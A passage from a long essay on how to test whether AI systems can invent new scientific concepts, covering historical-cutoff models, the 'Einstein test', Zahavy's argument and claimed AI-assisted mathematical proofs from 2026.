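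4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for a measurement, they supply it, provided someone could have made it at the time.
5. The system works until it claims success or gives up, and the experts compare its answer with the historical theory.

Developers can't tailor a system to relativity under this protocol, because they submit the design before the committee chooses the breakthrough. The protocol doesn't specify how long the system may run or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. An answer counts as a success if it is formally equivalent to the historical theory, or better.

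Formal equivalence is the wrong standard for judging whether a concept has changed. Before Einstein published special relativity in 1905, physicists already had one of its central formulas:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

In the formula for t′, t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, t′ is its time for a second observer moving at speed v relative to the first, and c is the speed of light. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Henri Poincaré called t′ "fictitious time", whereas Einstein took it to be time itself. A system that derived the formula from texts of 1904 could therefore match Einstein's mathematics and still have the old concept of time.

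A tester could tell the difference by asking about a clock that makes a round trip at 60 per cent of the speed of light. The square root is then 0.8, so when the clock at home shows ten years, the travelling clock shows eight. Someone who treats t′ as a mathematical convenience would expect both clocks to show ten. A physicist who believed that motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light, slows clocks would also answer eight. The tester should therefore also ask which of two clocks passing each other at a steady speed is really slow. For Einstein, each observer finds the other's clock slow, and neither is more correct.

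The cutoff date also matters. Zahavy dates Einstein's crucial idea, that a person in free fall feels no gravity, to 1907. Einstein published it that year, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. A model trained on all the physics up to 1911 could therefore have read the idea already, and would mainly have to find the mathematics. The completed theory predicts about twice as much bending, so a tester can check whether a model has gone beyond what it read by seeing whether it predicts the larger value. Testing whether the model could have had the idea itself would require texts that stop before the end of 1907.

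### A model that stops in 1900 and one that stops in 1930

Michael Hla tried this kind of test in March 2026 with a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The model came close to the idea of light quanta but did not reach it.

What counts as close needs some care. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light delivers its energy in separate portions, or quanta, and that the size of each portion is proportional to the light's frequency. Many texts from before 1900 discuss Newton's older idea that light is a stream of particles, so a model could write that light comes in separate pieces just by repeating Newton. Newton's particles lack the link between energy and frequency. Einstein used this link to explain how light knocks electrons out of metal:

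E = hf − W

E is the greatest energy an electron can leave with, h is a constant, f is the light's frequency, and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal. Suppose W is 2.3 units and each quantum of violet light carries 3.1 units. The electrons then leave with at most 0.8 units. Brighter violet light frees more electrons but doesn't give any of them more energy. Red light carries only 1.8 units per quantum, so it frees no electrons, however bright it is.

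Philipp Lenard reported only in 1902 that brightness doesn't affect the electrons' energy, so a tester with a pre-1900 model would have to put this result in the prompt, which reveals much of the answer. A better question would use something the model has read. Physicists had known since 1852 that fluorescent substances usually glow at a lower frequency than the light they absorb. Quanta explain this, because absorbing a small quantum doesn't supply enough energy to emit a larger one. Einstein gave this explanation. If a model offered it unprompted, it would be applying its idea to a second problem, which would be much better evidence than a sentence about light coming in pieces.

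*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion weights. Talkie learned from 260 billion tokens of English text up to the end of 1930, about 12 times as much text as Hla's model learned from. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted it among the largest models of its kind. General relativity cannot test talkie, because the theory was already 15 years old by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest later ideas instead, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on what a machine can compute. Turing's paper would suit a test of conceptual change because it replaced a loose notion of calculation with a precise one.

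The team started with a smaller task, writing short Python programs. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so talkie's training data should contain no code. The researchers put a few example programs in the prompt, set a new problem, and counted it as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The only correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that moves them back.

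Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. It might, but a model with 100 attempts could also make the right one-character change by luck. The test program, not talkie, picked out the attempt that worked. To meet the criterion of invention with selection, talkie would have had to recognize the right program itself.

### Keeping later knowledge out

Telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date is much cheaper than training a model only on old texts. But according to *Time Machine Experiments*, such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model told that it is 1906 might avoid the word "relativity" but still use later knowledge to select which experiments to consider.

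*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) concludes that training a model from scratch on period texts is the only method guaranteed to avoid later ideas. Its example is GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. Training it would have cost about $1,440 on rented computers. The model's writing was less fluent and cogent than real books of the period.

Talkie shows that keeping later knowledge out of a model depends on how accurately its training documents are dated. An old book can include a modern introduction or footnotes, and a modern text can be misdated in a library's records. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier talkie with 7 billion weights still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. The 13-billion version also contained some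 details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

There are two common ways to look for leaks, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) applies both to several historical models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The first measures how surprising a description of each event is to a model. Surprise is counted in bits, so a word the model gave a probability of one half adds one bit, and a word it gave a probability of one quarter adds two. Descriptions of events after the cutoff should be more surprising. The second is to ask the model about the events, and a correct answer about one after the cutoff suggests a leak. Levine and colleagues measured surprise for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. It rose after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, even though talkie had some knowledge of the 1940s. A rise in average surprise therefore doesn't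 show that a model is free of leaks.

Even if a model shows no knowledge of later wars and presidents, its training texts may still contain the theory being tested, and one editor's footnote about relativity might be enough to spoil the test. The tester should therefore also search the texts for the theory's vocabulary and for later measurements, such as those of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. If the model finds the theory, the tester should look for the training documents that most resemble its answer and retrain the model without any that turn out to be modern.

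Transcribing the texts can introduce errors and new leaks. Everything in talkie's collection had to be transcribed from paper, and conventional software makes many mistakes on old print. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such software's transcriptions performed only 30 per cent as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. The software probably makes more mistakes on formulas than on prose, which is a particular problem for physics. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

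Teaching a historical model to hold a conversation also risks introducing modern influences. Levine and colleagues first used letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and other period books to train talkie, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to converse with it. They admit that this influenced its behaviour, and the smaller version began to answer in the style of internet lists. A judge model trained on modern physics could unintentionally reward a modern-sounding explanation.

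### Disguised discoveries and invented worlds

A tester can also use a modern model and disguise the discovery. In a workshop abstract, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues propose rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. The abstract gives no results. A model may still recognize the discovery. For example, if a puzzle describes a man who falls off a roof and feels no weight, replacing "gravity" with an invented word is unlikely to stop a model from connecting it to Einstein.

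Their longer paper, *AInstein* (2025), therefore uses less famous work, 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. One language model rewrites each paper's summary as a problem, leaving out the solution. Another proposes a solution and revises it using its own criticism and that of a second model. A model acting as judge then assesses whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matches the published approach. With GPT-OSS-120B, the best of three open models, the judge rated more than 70 per cent of the proposals successful, but at most about 19 per cent matched the published approach.

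Mishra and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the models were solving problems rather than recalling answers. But a proposal can differ from one paper's solution and still come from another paper, which weakens that evidence. In one of their examples, the published method borrowed from networks that imitate the brain's electrical pulses, while the models suggested well-established statistical techniques. Nobody built the proposals to see whether they worked. In a separate study, 20 researchers compared the models' proposals with published solutions. Excluding ties, they judged the models' proposals better at solving the problem in 73.5 per cent of comparisons and more original in 65.2 per cent, but found no significant difference in feasibility. Agreement between the researchers was only fair.

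The examples are more informative than the percentages. One problem, about storing hierarchical data, required moving a known method into curved space, and two models found the published solution. Another task was to speed up AI agents. The published solution used a trick from computer processors, which start on the likely next step before it is certain to be needed. Both models missed this and suggested routine improvements. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models do well with familiar methods and badly when a solution has to come from another field. If so, the models had trouble transferring existing ideas between fields, which doesn't require forming a new concept.

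*InquiTree* (2026) compares agents' performance on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff and reports that they do worse on the later ones. This method lets testers use modern models without disguising the test material, though the publication date is only a rough guide to what a model has seen, because a paper's ideas may circulate earlier. Shalyt and colleagues suggest putting a system in an artificial world with hidden laws, so that the answers can't be in its training data. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) takes a similar approach and checks both whether the system's law predicts correctly and whether the system has identified the structure behind the behaviour. The results depend on how unfamiliar the laws are, because if physicists already have a word for a hidden law, a system could find it by trying the concepts it knows.

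### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models would fail the Einstein test for reasons unrelated to leaks or a shortage of old books. His starting point is a diagram in a letter from Einstein to his friend Maurice Solovine, which *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) dates to 1952. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks these against experience. Zahavy's argument about the jump runs as follows:

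1. Observations did not force general relativity on anyone, so Einstein did not reach it by induction, which means generalizing from data.
2. Axioms are the starting points of deduction, so he did not deduce them.
3. He must have used a further kind of inference called abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling. He did this by imagining what a person would feel while falling or while standing in an accelerating lift.
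4. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they have no physical experience with which to imagine such scenes.
5. Language models therefore cannot make the jump.

Zahavy is right that physicists had little trouble with Newton's theory in 1907. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, Newton's assumption that a body's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it. The one known anomaly was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Zahavy adds that a system searching for the shortest theory might have added a planet instead of adopting a new geometry of space and time.

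Observations did little to help Einstein invent general relativity, but they did more to help him choose it over his 1913 draft. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that the draft got Mercury's orbit wrong, and in November he showed that his new equations got it right.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) takes up the same theme with Max Planck, whose problem was quite different. The physics of the 1890s implied that every possible vibration of the radiation in a hot oven has the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Since there is no limit to how fast the vibrations can be, the total energy would be infinite. Planck's formula of 1900 makes the average depend on the frequency f:

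average energy = hf / (e^(hf/kT) − 1)

If hf is a tenth of kT, the average energy is 0.95 kT, close to the old value. If hf is ten times kT, it is only about 0.0005 kT, so fast vibrations contribute little and the total is finite. The paper argues that scientists can absorb small discrepancies by adjusting a theory, but that a contradiction without limit requires new axioms. General relativity is a counterexample, because Einstein replaced Newton's theory over a small discrepancy and a conflict of principles. Planck's case shows that Zahavy's claim about scarce data doesn't hold for every new theory either. Shalyt and colleagues class Planck's early formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fitted the data before anyone knew why. A curve-fitting program might have found the formula, but not the idea of quanta.

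Axioms can't be deduced, but that isn't enough to support Zahavy's argument, because a system can guess at axioms, work out what follows, and keep the ones that hold up. Zahavy himself thinks that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, and that it could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light. He also thinks that current systems could in theory find a mistaken assumption by trying different subsets. Einstein could have used such help. In 1913 his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but the two men mistakenly thought these disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity, so they dropped them and lost two years.

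Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein had settled on by 1913. Seven requirements have only 128 subsets, few enough to check one by one. But a system that had to pick the seven from 1,000 plausible principles would face about 194 quadrillion combinations. Einstein evidently had some way of telling which principles to try, an ability Zahavy calls abduction. Zahavy's argument shows that this ability matters, but it leaves open whether a language model can have it.

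Zahavy also accepts that the ARC-AGI puzzles test abduction, since a solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. He wrote in January 2026, before GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC Prize's games without instructions. If working out those rules is abduction, some AI systems can do it, and his conclusion depends entirely on his claim that physical experience is necessary.

The need for sensory experience is doubtful. Einstein had never stood in a lift accelerating through empty space. He imagined the scene from ordinary experiences of falling and being pushed, which books describe at length, though it is an open question whether descriptions are enough. Zahavy makes an exception for mathematics, where he thinks an abstract landscape can replace sensory experience, and he mentions that Kepler was guided by a belief that the Sun was central. Neither example involves bodily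 sensation. His evidence that models fit data without finding the law behind it comes from a study of planetary orbits by Vafa and colleagues, and he reports no experiment of his own.

Zahavy does make a testable proposal. Some recent AI systems generate simulated worlds in which an agent can act, and he thinks future versions could let the agent cut a lift's cable and see what happens. A researcher could give the same historical model the Einstein test with and without such a simulator. If the model succeeded only with the simulator, that would support Zahavy, provided the simulator did not already contain the answer.

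### Whether AI in physics is moving away from theories

Shalyt and colleagues worry more about what people are building AI systems to do than about what the systems can't do. They describe physics as progressing from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to laws that fit the data, such as Kepler's, and then to theories built on principles, such as Newton's and Einstein's. To them, AI seems to be moving in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON searched for explicit formulas, while the best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without giving a formula.

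They sort discoveries into three categories. Category A contains new solutions and capabilities, Category B new equations and laws, and Category C new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. They say no AI system has made a Category C discovery. They think the main difficulty is judging which new ideas deserve years of work, rather than coming up with them, since a large enough search will produce plenty. Physicists rarely write down how they make such judgements, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards a field's consensus, which makes it harder for them to stick with an unusual idea for years, as Einstein did.

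This diagnosis fits the fifth question well because it places the weakness in selection rather than invention. The historical claim is less secure. It rests on an impression of which achievements are most visible, not on a count, and Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to researchers' incentives. Some of their examples also go against the claim, such as the explicit formulas that language models helped find in particle physics in 2026.

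An empty Category C also doesn't mean that no AI system has changed a concept. The category covers very large changes, but a child can learn to separate weight from density without new mathematics. Some of the category boundaries are also odd. Shalyt and colleagues put the Standard Model of particle physics in Category B, yet they end by asking whether AI could discover the next one.

Their most useful suggestion is a program that would let a model propose temporary axioms, use algebra software to derive their consequences, and change the axioms when they lead to a contradiction. A proof checker, by contrast, takes the axioms as given and tests whether a conclusion follows. Zahavy's argument does not rule out this kind of search over axioms. Such a search still needs a verifier, and checking only for consistency is a weak test, since many consistent theories are false.

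### Making the test fair

If talkie or Hla's model failed to invent a theory, the most likely explanation would be that it didn't understand the physics of its own time. To check this, a tester can use a second model from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. Levine and colleagues trained it on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of training computation as talkie, so its training data probably covers relativity. The tester can tell this model that a person in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from acceleration, and ask what happens to a beam of light that crosses the box. If it can't work out that the beam bends, a model of this size can't do the necessary physics even when given the idea, and the failure of the model trained on old texts doesn't show whether it could invent a theory.

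Larger historical models will help, up to a point. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which came out in 2022 and is far less capable than today's leading models. A test with a cutoff of 1911 or 1906 would leave even less text for training. Talkie's collection is also almost entirely in English, while Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German. It may therefore never be possible to run the Einstein test on a model as strong as the ones people most want to judge.

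Almost no human would pass a test that required discovering general relativity. Thousands of physicists had the same evidence as Einstein and did not find the theory, and he needed eight years, a mathematician's help and several wrong turns. The other physicists' failure does not show that they were unable to revise a concept. A more sensible test would begin with a smaller discovery, such as isotopes. Around 1910, chemists were finding radioactive substances that differed in atomic weight but that no chemical method could separate. Chemists had expected each element to have a single atomic weight, but Frederick Soddy concluded that atoms of one element can have different weights. The word "isotope" dates from 1913. Soddy had split a concept, much as children do when they learn to distinguish heavy objects from dense materials. A tester could give the measurements to a model trained only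 on texts up to 1909 and ask it to predict how two such substances would behave in new experiments.

The prompt can easily give the idea away. Asking what a falling man feels supplies the thought that Zahavy considers the heart of the discovery of general relativity, and even a list containing only Mercury's orbit and the speed of light narrows the search. A tester can start with a long list of the period's open problems, including some that led nowhere, and become more specific only if the system gets stuck. She should report how much help the system had received when it succeeded. She can also write equally suggestive prompts for false theories, such as the existence of the planet Vulcan. A system that proposes Vulcan just as readily is probably following the prompt.

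Graders who know the answer are another source of false positives, because they may read a vague remark about falling and floating as the beginning of general relativity. The risk grows with the number of answers they read. If one answer in 500 contains such a remark by chance, the probability of finding at least one among 1,000 answers is about 86 per cent. The model should therefore choose its own best answer before anyone reads the rest. Graders should then see that answer mixed with others that the model wrote after reading scrambled evidence, without knowing which is which.

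With these precautions, different results would support quite different conclusions.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| **The system finds the principle without hints, prefers it to its own alternatives and uses it to make correct new predictions** | Invention with selection, in at least one case |
| **It succeeds only after a prompt that describes the idea** | It can work with a new idea that someone else supplies |
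| **It derives the equations from principles in the prompt** | Deduction, which Zahavy already expects |
| **It gives the right formula with the old meaning** | No change of concept |
| **It fails, but its modern twin can do the physics when given the idea** | Some evidence that models of this size cannot invent the concept |
| **It fails, and so does its twin** | Nothing about invention |

A single success would refute the claim that language models can't make the jump to a new theory, at least if the model had learned only from text, but it would not show how often they can. If a model failed once, even a capable one, it might still have succeeded with more attempts or on a different discovery.

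Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that systems could rediscover old theories and master artificial worlds but still produce nothing comparable in physics today. They think this would suggest that the remaining theories are too complicated to find or too hard to test. Another explanation would be that the Einstein test gives a system help that nobody can give it on an open question. Whoever sets the test knows that a better theory exists and roughly which evidence leads to it, so they have already done part of the work by choosing the problem.

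## Judging whether AI research results contain new concepts

Unlike the Einstein test, an open problem has no known answer that a tester could give away, and its solution can't be in the training data unless other researchers have overlooked it. But the evidence usually comes from a company's announcement instead of a controlled test, and a correct proof may contain no new ideas. In March 2026, the mathematician Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a "genuinely new idea and/or concept", according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture.

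### How to read a claimed discovery

Six questions help to separate a new concept from a new answer:

1. **Who posed the problem?** Whoever states a conjecture has already chosen its concepts and what counts as an answer. A reader should also check that the system solved the intended version. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its model had solved problem 124 on a list of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a condition in two of his three papers on the problem. Without the condition, the answer followed from a known result.
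2. **Who supplied the definitions?** A concept may come from the problem, the literature, a person working with the system, or the system itself. A new term is weak evidence because it may only abbreviate old ones.
3. **What in the solution is new?** Sometimes only the answer is. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about which polynomial formulas can be reversed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as an explicit formula found with Claude. Anyone can check such a formula by calculation, without learning a new concept.
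4. **Can experts trace the ideas to earlier work?** Spektrum also describes OpenAI's claim in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. It turned out that GPT-5 had found little-noticed solutions on the internet.
5. **Has anyone reused it?** A useful concept should help with problems other than the one it came from. For example, GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which says that a network with enough connections must contain every tree-shaped pattern of a given size. The mathematicians behind *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026) then adapted its counting argument to prove a more general conjecture, without further help from AI. Their work shows that the argument is reusable, though not that it contains a new concept.
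6. **Who judged it worth having?** A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true but not that its ideas are useful. Companies also choose which successes to announce. Epoch AI, a research organization, recommends fixing a list of problems in advance and reporting the result for every one.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance equalled one unit. For example, a grid point has 12 others at distance 5. Four lie along its row and column. The other eight lie three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is a distance of 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². Ignoring the edges, each point belongs to 12 pairs and each pair contains two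 points, so there are about 6n pairs.

With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows roughly as

n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant. The term log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI's model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, as OpenAI (2026) notes in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. If the number of pairs grows as n^1.014, multiplying the number of points by 10^100 gives each point about 25 times as many partners, whatever the starting number. Under Erdős's formula, this factor shrinks as the set grows. ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians*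 reports that even Sawin's version produces more pairs than Erdős's formula only from around 10^2,000,000 points.

### How the construction works

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version of it, in which Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, also give their separate opinions of its ideas. The construction has five main steps:

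1. **Treat points as numbers.** A grid point a steps across and b steps up corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers Gaussian integers. Adding (3 + 4i)/5 to a point moves it exactly one unit, so a set has many unit distances if many such moves connect its points.
2. **Get the moves from prime numbers.** Some ordinary primes split into two factors in the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives the move (3 + 4i)/5. Every other prime that splits offers a further choice between two factors, so s such primes give at least 2ˢ moves. Erdős's grid in effect uses more and more primes. But more primes mean larger denominators and a finer grid with many more points, which cancels most of the gain.
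3. **Keep the primes and enlarge the number system.** The Gaussian integers belong to a large family of number systems called number fields. In a bigger field, a single ordinary prime such as 101 can split into many factors. The model therefore kept a fixed set of primes and used fields of higher and higher degree, a measure of their size. The number of moves can then grow exponentially while the denominator stays the same.
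4. **Limit the costs.** Bigger fields usually have their points spread more thinly, and not every choice of factors yields a usable move. These costs could easily wipe out the gain. But number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build endless towers of fields in which the costs grow slowly enough.
5. **Project the points onto the plane.** The points of a large field form a regular pattern in many dimensions. The construction takes the ones within a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which is a complex number and therefore a point in the plane. The fields are of a kind in which a move of length one in one coordinate has length one in all of them, so most moves don't lead far outside the region.

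The numbers of points and pairs both grow exponentially with the degree of the field. For example, if a field of degree f gave 100ᶠ points and 110ᶠ pairs, the number of pairs would be the number of points raised to the power log 110/log 100, or about 1.02, for every f. In the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

### Whether the disproof contains a new concept

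Erdős posed the problem, and the definitions came from established number theory. Alon and colleagues say the main novelty is letting the degree of the field grow without limit. They trace most of the rest to earlier papers. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce suitable numbers from primes that split. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers of fields with stronger properties than the proof needed. Other researchers had used such towers to design codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions, so even the step from these fields to geometry had precedents.

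At least one person had already thought of the main idea. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He considered letting the degree increase but found this "very scary", because so many changing quantities are hard to track and the approach often fails. Sawin explains that there was little to encourage anyone to try, because fixing a field of any degree and taking more and more of its points gives the same result as Erdős's, which suggests that the choice of field doesn't matter.

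The nine mathematicians describe the originality of the proof differently. Arul Shankar says it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas", and he emphasizes the switch from a fixed field with changing primes to fixed primes with a changing field. He adds that number theorists often make this switch in other work, but that letting the degree grow is much less common. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural though highly non-trivial generalization of the original grid. He thinks mathematicians can learn from it that deep number theory matters to such problems, but he finds no powerful new geometric tools in it. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's, though without the AI's result they would have had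 no reason to look.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, offers a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. Imagine giving an expert hints written in the shortest possible code until she can find the proof. If the hints take k bits and she then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t,

because without the hints she could try all 2ᵏ sequences of that length. Ten bits would give her 1,024 sequences to try, while 40 bits would give her about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. This could take a single bit, though it is worth more than that because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Later hints would suggest generalizing Erdős's grid, then trying fields of increasing degree while limiting the size of the primes. Gowers thinks that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than for the proof by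 Larry Guth and Nets Katz of a related conjecture in 2010. He admits that he is speculating.

A new concept usually needs a long hint, because the hint has to explain something the expert has no word for. But "Divide the weight by the volume" is a short hint that contains a concept children take years to acquire. The short list therefore suggests that the proof mostly combines known ideas, but it doesn't rule out a new concept.

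According to Zhang, who draws on a report in *Nature*, Sendhil Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance. He said that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions and combined ideas from the literature, rather than finding the disproof by brute force. His view is compatible with most of what the nine mathematicians wrote. A fixed set of primes in an ever larger field is plausibly such an abstraction, since it picks out a family of arrangements that geometers had not considered.

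Whether that abstraction counts as a concept depends partly on whether it helps with other problems. Sawin tried to extend the method to two related problems, the number of different distances among points in the plane and the number of unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. His improvement of the original bound shows that people can work with the idea, but it concerns the same problem. For now, the disproof is strong evidence of cross-domain inference but only modest evidence of a new concept.

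The model did at least part of the selecting. Shankar read its chain of thought and found that it went quickly through many ideas from across mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. The model also spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts expected a proof. Alon and colleagues say the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used another OpenAI system to improve the presentation.

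People chose the problem and decided to publicize this success. OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Wood warns that the result doesn't show how often AI wrongly claims to have a proof. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that OpenAI should have shown that earlier models could not solve the problem, and cites a mathematician who got a publicly available model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce the result. Whether earlier models could solve the problem matters for a claim that the new model is more capable, but it matters less for whether the idea was new, especially since anyone who repeats the experiment now knows that the conjecture is false and can give the model that valuable hint.

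A month earlier, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem, number 1196, with a strategy that surprised specialists, according to Nature (2026). Physics World quotes the mathematician Jared Lichtman, who called the proof a "Book Proof", meaning one so elegant that God would have written it down. But an unexpected strategy can still use familiar concepts.

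### Proofs that computers checked before people understood them

By the end of 2026, mathematicians could often confirm that an AI proof was correct long before they understood it. This delay makes it harder to answer the third and fourth questions, about what is new and where it comes from.

#### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In November the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2008. The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial whose inputs are bits varies enough from one input to another, at least one of the bits must have a large influence on it. An ordinary computer could look up that bit first, then find the next influential one, and so on, so quantum computers would have no exponential advantage on most random data, at least when speed is measured by the number of bits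 they have to look up.

PSI's David Turturean chose the problem and built a system around a model from Anthropic, which produced a complete proof by the third day. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted the four final theorems without gaps or added assumptions, and that two independent versions of the checker gave the same result. But people still had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the published conjecture. No machine had checked the accompanying article, no other specialists had reviewed it, and one of its theorems relied on an earlier result that nobody had put into Lean.

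Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) identifies the key step in the proof as a new combinatorial inequality, which comes from pairing strings of bits in a special way. The proof also builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four Stanford researchers who wrote a detailed explanation of the proof said it combines known ideas in a completely new and more complicated way, according to 72news.ru (2026), relaying *New Scientist*. Lovett said that it gives mathematicians techniques they can adopt. Aaronson thinks the proof is correct but doesn't fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

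These comments point to a new tool made from existing concepts. The tool could become a concept in its own right if mathematicians find the same pairing useful for other problems.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

Later in November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and a proof in Lean, but no conventional paper. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which are responsible for Lean and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Independent tools confirmed that the proof was of the standard statement, and separate programs checked its steps. The certification covers the classical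 hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked the work on his own computer.

Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one specific contribution by Claude, which suggested how long the argument's chain of theta lifts should be. Theta lifts carry mathematical objects from one setting to another. They are an established technique, so this example shows a good choice within a known method. It is little evidence about the rest of the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines, and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics.

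The mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understood the proof at the time. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, criticized Alpöge for releasing it in that state. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Héctor Pasten said that a correct proof, once understood, would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Such a dictionary could well contain new concepts, but until people understand the proof, they can't say what those concepts are or whether Claude, Alpöge or earlier mathematicians supplied them.

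The Lean code does make one test easier, because it contains every definition in full. Researchers could apply the repaired version of Cao and Yang's criterion by comparing the number of lines a definition takes up with the number it saves in later lemmas. They would then have to check whether the definition already existed in Lean's library and whether it shortens proofs of unrelated theorems. The second check is needed because a long automatically written proof may be repetitive, so a saving within that proof could just reflect poor writing.

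#### Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts

In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. By November, the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it, according to Head Topics' *Levent Alpoge claims Claude AI helped prove Riemann Hypothesis, pending verification*.

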